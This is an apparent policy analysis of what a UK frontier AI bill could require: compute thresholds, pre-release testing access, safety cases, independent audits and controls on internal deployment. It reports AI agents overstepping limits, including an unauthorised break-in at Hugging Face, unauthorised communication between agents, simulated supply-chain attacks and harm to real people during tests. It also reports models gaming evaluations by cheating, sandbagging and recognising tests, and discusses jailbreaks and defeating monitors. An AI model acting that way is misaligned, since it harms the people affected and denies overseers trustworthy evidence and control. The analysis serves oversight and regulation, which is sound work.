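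A fixed computing threshold, though, becomes less suitable over time for two reasons. First, computing gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold. The technology investor David Sacks made this objection to Anthropic's draft bill, which uses 10²⁵ operations, and warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces his post. Second, better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would answer Sacks's objection but make it easier for dangerous models to escape the law.

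Revenue is easy to check from company accounts, and a revenue test spares start-ups that could not pay for a compliance department. But the test could miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a very dangerous model without selling anything, or a developer that gives its models away. The Chinese open-weight models that worry the committee spread by being given away. Revenue works better for deciding how much paperwork a covered company must do than for deciding whether the law covers it.

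Measured capability comes closest to what Parliament cares about. If a model can break into a well-defended network, it hardly matters how many operations were used to train it. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains part of the problem. Developers justify a release partly by showing that the model's abilities stay below some ceiling, but once a model passes every available test, the tests no longer establish a ceiling. Capability tests also come late, because they require at least a partly trained model.

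OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between compute and capability. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives his figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability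 index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 against 149. A statutory limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring its own safety problems. He would instead look at what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and what share of the work on new systems AI already does.

The last option is to let a regulator designate companies or models individually. The European Commission can do this under the AI Act for a model below the compute line, using evidence such as test results and the number of users. Britain has a precedent in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the Competition and Markets Authority impose special duties on a technology company after an investigation, provided the company's turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion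 in the UK.

Designation can cover unexpected cases that a formula would miss, but it takes time and invites legal challenge. The authority opened its investigation into Google's search business in January 2025 and designated the company in October. A frontier developer may release several models in nine months, so it would make more sense to designate the developer and apply the duties to all its advanced models, including unfinished ones.

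These tests work better in combination. The law could require developers above a low compute threshold only to notify the regulator, which would cost a start-up very little. The regulator would then use evidence of capability to decide which of these companies should carry the full duties. Parliament would have to accept that officials, within limits set by the Act, decide who is covered. The Act would also need to let ministers change the threshold by regulations, with a vote in both Houses, because passing a new Act every year is unrealistic. The committee says that regulation must become more flexible to keep pace with the technology.

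### One Claude model under two laws

According to Radar Digital, for example, Kaplan disclosed in early December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. A LessWrong user passed on a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning and other later training (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

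Anthropic has not published totals for each model, but an outside guess gives something to work with. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suggested that the Claude Opus 4 models might use about 450 billion parameters at a time and might have learned from about 60 tokens, or fragments of text, for each one. That makes 27 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. So:

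6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose that reinforcement learning added another 1 × 10²⁵, for a total of 8.3 × 10²⁵.

This model is more than eight times over the threshold in the EU's law. The law therefore presumes that it poses systemic risk, so Anthropic must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The company may contest the presumption, but it has to make the case that the model is safer.

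In California, the same model falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it does not count as a frontier model. Anthropic would still have duties under SB 53 if it had trained any other model above that threshold, and Nesov thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well qualify. But Anthropic's published safety framework would not have to cover this model, and the state's reporting rule would not apply if this model escaped.

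Whether a law covers a model can also depend on how computing is counted. The EU counts the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but does not mention artificial data. If Anthropic had spent 2 × 10²⁵ operations producing such data, the European method would give a total of 1.03 × 10²⁶, and a California law that counted in the same way would cover the model. A British Bill that set a computing threshold without a counting rule would let each developer choose the method that suited it.

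Nesov had earlier put the figure at 3 × 10²⁶, about four times his new guess and well over California's threshold. If someone who follows the subject closely can be wrong by that much, a regulator cannot rely on outside estimates. The Bill would need to require developers to disclose their totals and keep records that an inspector can check.

The amount of computation needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods discovered since then could produce an equally able model with a third as many. California's law would not cover that model, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold would be much safer for Britain to copy than California's, as long as crossing it at first requires only notification and not the full set of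 duties.

### How other industries decide what is tolerable

Defining which companies are covered doesn't settle how much risk they may run. Britain has long dealt with this question in workplace safety, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public exposed to somebody else's activity. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the company must reduce the risk until any further step would cost grossly more than the safety it would bring.

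The HSE also considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. California's definition of catastrophe starts at almost the same number of casualties, but counts serious injuries as well as deaths. It refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" without giving a frequency, so two companies could interpret it very differently.

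Nuclear and aviation regulators set stricter limits. For accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 or more people, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's basic level is 1 in 100,000 a year, and its objective is 1 in 10 million. In aviation, a failure that would destroy a large aircraft must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers derived this limit from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once every million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. The engineers assumed that an aircraft had a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that tenth equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

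Frontier AI has no comparable record. By a common statistical rule, after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. To demonstrate the HSE's 1 in 5,000 from experience alone, a developer would need 15,000 years of operation without a disaster. Running many copies of a model at once would build up experience faster, but the copies would share the same faults, so the trials would not be independent.

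Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to learn from, so they calculate the risk. If a pump fails once in a thousand demands and its backup also fails once in a thousand, both should fail together about once in a million, provided that nothing disables both at the same time. That condition is doubtful for AI. A developer may train a model to refuse, use a second model to monitor it and run it on a sealed computer, but an agent trying to escape can search for a method that defeats all three safeguards. The July agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate that nobody had authorised. If one method can defeat all the safeguards, multiplying their separate failure rates would understate the risk.

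A numerical limit in the Bill would therefore look more precise than the evidence behind it, and companies would have an incentive to produce estimates just below it. Other parts of the older systems would work better for AI. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and in a prosecution the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A court could apply that duty to a developer without an estimate of probability, and could ask why the developer had left out a precaution that its competitors used.

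Biological laboratory safety is another model. American safety officials match a laboratory's precautions to the harm a germ could do if it escaped, even when no one can calculate the chance of a leak. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would apply the same idea to AI. US government agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, test them against real incidents and set safeguards for each level. China's cybersecurity standards committee has also published principles for grading AI risks (TC260, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, 2026).

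Company frameworks already work roughly this way, so the main change would be who writes the levels. The method still depends on measuring capability, which has the problems described above, and it can be too strict on a capable model with excellent safeguards. But officials would be judging what a model can do, and they have far more evidence about that than about the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

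### Reaching developers in the United States and China

A UK law could cover developers based in the United States and China if they do business in Britain, although the committee describes developers in those countries as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Courts usually presume that an Act applies only within the UK, but Parliament can provide otherwise and often has. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers foreign websites if they have a significant number of British users or aim their services at Britain. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, and generally requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, has its headquarters in London.

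The law's reach depends on which link to the UK it requires. A duty tied to the place of training would miss almost every frontier model, and Getty's abandoned claim against Stability AI showed how hard it can be to prove that training happened in Britain. A duty tied to supply in the UK would cover ChatGPT and Claude. But if it applied only to the model on sale, it would miss the kind of event that prompted the call for a law, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test. The Bill could instead provide that a company supplying any frontier model to British customers must meet certain duties for all its frontier models, including those it has not released. American companies would probably object that this gives British officials a say over laboratories in San Francisco, and the US government might agree.

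Such a clause is easier to write than to enforce. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under the Online Safety Act for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court. A frontier developer with British offices, staff and corporate customers has much more to lose than 4chan. But Britain produces only about 3% of the world's output, and a company that found the rules too costly could delay its products there or leave. Duties similar to those in the EU or California would reduce that risk, because the company would already be doing most of the work.

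Open-weight models from China are the hardest case. The developer may have no office, customers or revenue in Britain, even though thousands of people there run its model. The law could make cloud companies check a model before offering it to customers, or bar public bodies from buying services built on untested models. These rules would put duties on deployers and intermediaries. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent harm, and when the developer is out of reach, that may be a British cloud company. Nobody could realistically check copies that people download and run on their own computers.

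## Getting access to models and checking safety claims before release

Three of the committee's ten gaps concern access to models, independent verification and evidence of safety before release. A drafter can treat these as one procedure for the developers the Bill covers. An outside body obtains and tests the model, the developer submits its own evidence, and the outside body compares that evidence with its test results before customers can use the model. AISI already tests models on a voluntary basis, so its record is the best guide to what a law would add.

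### AISI's testing so far

The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained after its first year that it negotiates access with each company and has concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models of the day. Its staff measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. They also try to defeat the safeguards that stop customers from using those abilities, and look for signs that a model will act against its users' intentions.

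The public cannot tell exactly which models AISI has tested before release. Google DeepMind gave AISI access to Gemini 3 before its release in late 2025, and AISI has published results from a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But when an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given equivalent access to their latest models, Narayan replied in January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing. He later told Parliament that more than 30 models had been tested, but nobody outside government can check that total against a list. A Bill could easily fix this by requiring the testing body to name each model it has examined once the model is on sale.

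The AI Security Institute's (AISI) published findings are often alarming. In spring 2026, according to the institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulated cyberattacks. In September, AISI staff found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other organisations rely on. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than companies do.

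AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than a hundred technical experts. The government announced £120 million for it in October 2026. For comparison, METR, the American nonprofit that investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Companies that AISI tests fund some of its work. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, through which AISI funds research on making AI act as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project spends the money on research grants, not on testing models. Still, a body with the power to judge OpenAI's models should not depend on OpenAI's goodwill for any of its programmes. Financial firms pay for their regulator through a compulsory levy, and AI developers could do the same.

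### How access broke down in September 2026

In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite a voluntary agreement made at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported the finding at the time.

A more serious failure came this autumn. By 9 September 2026 Anthropic had declined to submit its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for British testing before release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in the UK that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Two weeks later, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. An American official gave the reason: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, *White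 House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and Kelly reported that AISI would not get to test them first (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

However, METR, an American nonprofit, had evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, though the British government's own testers apparently had not.

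The White House reversed its position by 11 October, after lobbying by Narayan, and AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, counting from when the press revealed the request. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before the press reports, so its cooperation lapsed for a month or more.

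A statutory power would have helped with only some of this. Companies can refuse a request from the White House, and a conflicting duty under British law would have given them a reason to do so. But earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Stan. If Washington issued such an order again, a company could not obey both governments. Britain's practical sanction would be to ban sales of the model until testers had seen it, which would also hurt British customers.

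The wording of the duty would also matter. A duty limited to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to a group of American organisations.

Problems at AISI itself have also interrupted testing. In August it disclosed that agents under evaluation had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how staff tightened limits on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed the design of their tests before resuming most work at the end of September. If the law had made release conditional on an AISI test, this pause could have delayed the release of every frontier model in the country. The Bill would need to provide for a second qualified tester or set a rule for when the tester cannot work.

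### What a power of access should cover

A UK law could start from the text of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model through its normal interface or by deeper technical means, including access to the source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission may use the power only to investigate a systemic risk, or to assess compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it, so routine testing before release would require a broader power.

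The AI Security Institute (AISI) may not be the right body to hold the power to require access to models before release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI staff wrote that they are not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, although their recommended practices could later inform formal standards. Parliament could give the power to the separate regulator that the committee wants and let AISI's specialists carry out the tests for that regulator.

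The Bill would also have to specify which version of a model testers receive. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so results from an early snapshot may not apply to the released product. But testers who wait for the final version may have only a few days to examine it. A sensible compromise is to require access to a nearly finished snapshot and then to the release version, with a record of the changes in between. The developer could also submit a digital fingerprint of the released files, so an inspector could later confirm that the testers had seen the same model.

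Depth of access matters even more. A tester with only a customer's access sees a model through its safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block dangerous answers. If the model refuses to help with a weapon, the tester cannot tell whether it could have helped, which matters because safeguards can fail. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, inputs that unlock many kinds of forbidden answer, against the best-defended systems. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and the finished version, to measure how well the safeguards work.

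The deepest level of access includes the developer's internal test results, training methods and logs of what its models have done. An inspector can use these records to find out whether the developer got worrying test results and left them out of its evidence.

Testers also need enough time and computing power. AISI has found that an agent's measured ability changes when testers raise the limit on how much computing it may use. One reason is that a higher limit allows more attempts. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. The chance of at least one success is about 18% in 10 independent attempts and about 87% in 100. A test run on a smaller budget than a criminal's would therefore greatly understate the danger.

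METR's work gives some idea of how long a thorough examination takes. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on three weeks of similar work at OpenAI. A minimum testing period in the Bill would stop developers from handing over a model just before launch, and a maximum would stop a slow regulator from delaying the launch indefinitely.

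Developers can reasonably object that every extra copy of a model is another chance to steal it. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, warned that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Outside testers are targets too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

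The law could require testers to work on the developer's computers where possible, so that they never hold a copy of the model. But the developer may then be able to see the tests and prepare its next model for them. Only the state can run tests based on secret intelligence about weapons, and it would need its own secure computers for these. Officials who leak commercial secrets should face prosecution, as they already can under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 if they disclose a financial firm's confidential information without authority.

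### How a test can mislead

Even a tester with full access to a model can get a wrong result. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when, for example, it finds the answer in a file that the testers left accessible instead of breaking into the target. Its score is then a poor measure of its skill, and staff have to read the record of its work to find out what it did.

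A model can also perform worse than it is able to, which researchers call sandbagging. In an exercise AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team tried ten methods of detecting them but could not do so reliably. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes raised the other models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is another argument for deep access, because an ordinary customer cannot retrain a model in this way.

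Anthropic's clearest evaluations have become so easy that they no longer show gains in capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite the staff's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this may also be able to detect a safety test and behave well because of it.

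A clean safety test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model would cause serious harm if trusted with important work. If their test catches such a model 80% of the time and never flags a safe one, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If the harmful model usually recognises the test and behaves safely, so the test catches it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%. Kokotajlo's warning to the US Senate about safety tests rests on this reasoning.

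A Bill that let any model go on sale once it passed a fixed set of tests would therefore give the least reassurance about the most capable models. The developer should also have to explain why the test results are credible.

### What a safety case contains

The AI Security Institute defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. The context is part of the argument because a model may be safe as a customer service assistant but unsafe if it controls a power station.

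Britain has used safety cases in other industries for decades. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required offshore operators to submit a safety case and have the Health and Safety Executive accept it before starting work.

The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. AISI published a template for this argument in November 2024, using cyberattacks as the example. As models become more capable, developers can use it for fewer of them and have to argue instead that their safeguards will hold or that the model will not try to cause harm.

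Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case of this harder kind. Its first main part covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims. It argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the expected harm from known faults is small, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of fault.

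One of the eight claims is that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with four narrower arguments. It considers such misalignment unlikely based on its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones. Its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of how it trained the current models support only "somewhat unlikely".

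The overall claim is stronger than any single argument supporting it. That can be legitimate when the evidence is independent, since four independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds of a hidden fault together divide the odds by 16. But a model that recognises tests could have undermined both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones, in which case the two would not be independent. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations. A regulator judging the case would need to look for such shared weaknesses before checking individual results.

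METR's reviews show how outsiders can check a company's safety claims. METR (2026) assessed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, considering whether the company had supplied enough information and reasoned rigorously. The reviewers thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but they found several weak points in the reasoning. They disagreed with the company mainly about how reliably its alignment assessment would detect a fault. Reviews can also lead to corrections. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of another Anthropic report, from February, because it expected the company to change the public version.

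Reviewers and developers can agree that a model is safe enough and still disagree about what should happen next. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold the company had set. The company settles such disagreements itself when its policy is voluntary, but the Bill would have to say who settles them when the policy is required by law.

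Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because those involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. The independent adviser signed off the safety case even though its representative had not read the underlying reports. A Bill should therefore require a named reviewer to explain in writing which parts of a safety case they tested and how.

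Parliament would also need to choose the legal effect of a safety case. Requiring full approval in advance, as on oil platforms, would give the public the most protection, but the regulator would need many expert staff to keep up with releases. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models on a single day in September. Alternatively, a developer could file its case several weeks before release and go ahead unless the regulator objected. The lightest option is to make companies keep a case ready for inspection, but then the regulator might discover a serious error only after millions of people had started using the model.

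### When a model needs a new assessment

The committee suggests that a material change in a model's capabilities or safeguards should trigger a new assessment. This is better than requiring one only when a company launches a new product, because a model already on sale can become more dangerous under the same name. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a public model this year. AISI's work on computing limits shows that a model can also achieve more without retraining if users let it work for longer.

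The difficulty is deciding which changes are "material", because developers adjust their products constantly and a regulator that had to reassess a model after every adjustment would have little time for other work. For capabilities, the Bill could refer to a list of tests that the regulator keeps up to date, and require a new assessment when a score rises by more than the margin of error or the model reaches a higher hazard level. For safeguards, a change can count as material if it removes or weakens something the developer's safety case relied on, such as a particular filter.

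A developer should also have to tell the regulator when it changes the standard in a statutory safety case, and explain whether its models would have met the old one. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company acknowledges that its models may significantly help people trying to make such weapons but says they do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change.

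### Who should do the checking

Burnham has called for independent checks as part of an international agreement, but an "independent" checker may be a government body, a firm the developer pays, or an outside researcher the developer invites in.

Government testers have the clearest public duty. They have no clients to please and can use secret intelligence about what terrorists and hostile states are trying to do. But they have limited capacity and are exposed to politics, as the events of September showed. They may also keep their findings from the public.

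Paid auditors can expand faster than a government department. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, so its system is untested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set the standard for British auditing firms in sensitive fields and the UK Accreditation Service to certify firms that meet it. Certification would show that a firm is competent, but the firm would still have an interest in keeping clients who can hire another auditor.

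The best evidence on that problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories cut their emissions.

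British law already allows something similar. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to pay for a report by a "skilled person" the authority has chosen or approved, and Ofcom has the same power under the Online Safety Act. A Bill that copied this arrangement would make the developer pay for the audit without letting it pick a friendly auditor. The Gujarat results suggest that the regulator should also repeat a sample of the auditor's tests.

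Evaluators inside the laboratory can see things that no one outside can, but the company sets the terms of their visit. METR's recent work shows how much those terms vary:

| Subject of METR's work | What METR could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July incident | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, October | The company's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
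| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, August to October | Eleven weeks at the company, with interviews and internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did so extensively |

METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and said they had not changed any conclusions at Anthropic's request.

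METR refuses a fee, which makes it less dependent on the companies, but it still needs them to invite it back. A statutory right of entry would solve this. Voluntary arrangements also let a company's own bodies decide whether a review happens. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not asked for one.

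### What Anthropic removed from METR's findings

METR's longest investigation at Anthropic also led to the clearest dispute over who controls the evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

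In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so the public can see only part of the basis for the assessment. On Anthropic's own index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

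According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to stop its confidential information from speeding up competitors' work. This is a stronger reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had called on the industry in September to slow down, and publishing methods that speed up AI research would have had the opposite effect. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose each one served.

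METR had negotiated the right to publish its broadest conclusions about risk freely, to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and to state whether a finding depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that some information is missing, but they still have to take the conclusion on trust.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what a public report can leave out. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and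 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but readers could not see how close that estimate was to double.

A Bill could require companies to give the regulator and its auditors everything, but let them ask for particular passages to be withheld from publication if they give a reason for each. The Competition and Markets Authority already works this way under the Enterprise Act 2002. Before publishing a company's information, it must consider how much disclosure would harm the company's legitimate interests and whether the disclosure is necessary. Officials might well agree with Anthropic that a method for accelerating AI research should stay secret, but they would read it first and make the final decision themselves.

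## Controlling training and use inside the company

Developers use their strongest models inside the company before releasing them, so checks made shortly before release come too late to address some of the dangers. This internal deployment can last for months and may never lead to a public product. It is part of the fourth gap, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee discussed under the heading "Controls on internal deployment, training, and enforceable containment". The word "enforceable" is important for a drafter because developers already say they contain their models, but no British authority can make them do so or check that they have.

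### What a rule triggered by release would miss

A model inside the company can have more access than a customer would give it. Staff may let it edit the company's code, run experiments on the company's computers and help build the next model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from an internal test. A model's weights may also be stolen before launch, since they are at least as valuable then as those of a model on sale.

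Suppose the law requires developers to give the regulator safety evidence a month before releasing a model, and a developer starts using a model in-house in April and releases it in October. The regulator would first see the evidence in September, after the model had been on the company's systems for five months. If the model had escaped in June, the developer would not have broken this rule.

Some models may never reach the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an investigation for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported a debate at both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal deployment. A company could still sell products that rely on such a model, for example in science or for large businesses. A Bill that defined release as giving customers direct access to a model might not cover this arrangement.

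The EU's AI Act covers some internal use of general-purpose models. Under its recitals, the rules for these models do not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A British Bill could adopt the same exemption for ordinary models but not for frontier ones.

### How far AI now builds AI

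The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes how AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments for the companies that made them. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, although people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI calls this AI R&D automation. If the whole process ran without human intervention, it would be recursive self-improvement.

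Automation could speed up progress so much that testers and safety researchers fall behind. AISI also points out that each generation of AI systems shapes the next more as the systems do more of the work. An unnoticed fault in one model could therefore affect its successor before the company releases either.

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is accelerating development. They called it highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without people. They "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them. On 30 November, Burnham read two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of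 senior MPs who question the prime minister (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

Some press coverage made the letter sound more confident than it was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) says the letter stated that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, these are Burnham's own words, spoken between the two quotations.

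The directors expressed less doubt about the state of safety methods. According to the same newspaper report, they wrote that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This assessment is a better basis for legislation than a forecast of self-improvement, because it is reasonable to ask a developer that relies on those techniques to show that they work on the model it is using now.

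AISI has also measured how fast AI's hacking ability is growing, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. At a doubling time of five months, the newest models can complete tasks four times as long as the best models could ten months earlier, so a safety assessment can quickly go out of date. These figures concern hacking, and progress in AI research may happen at a different pace.

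The share of code that AI writes is a less useful measure, because coding is only part of research. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese review of research on self-improvement. If coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes that part five times faster, the project still takes 68% as long as before (60% plus 8%), so it goes only about 1.5 times faster. The same review describes today's self-improvement as a set of partial loops in which people still choose the goals, tests and budgets.

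Specialists disagree about how much further automation can go. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, set out the assumptions behind the disagreement and the kinds of evidence that could clarify it. Much of the relevant evidence is held by companies, including records of how much computing power goes to AI-run experiments and how often people overrule the results. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to produce its estimate of a twofold speed-up. Requiring companies to give a regulator these records would be useful whether or not full self-improvement happens.

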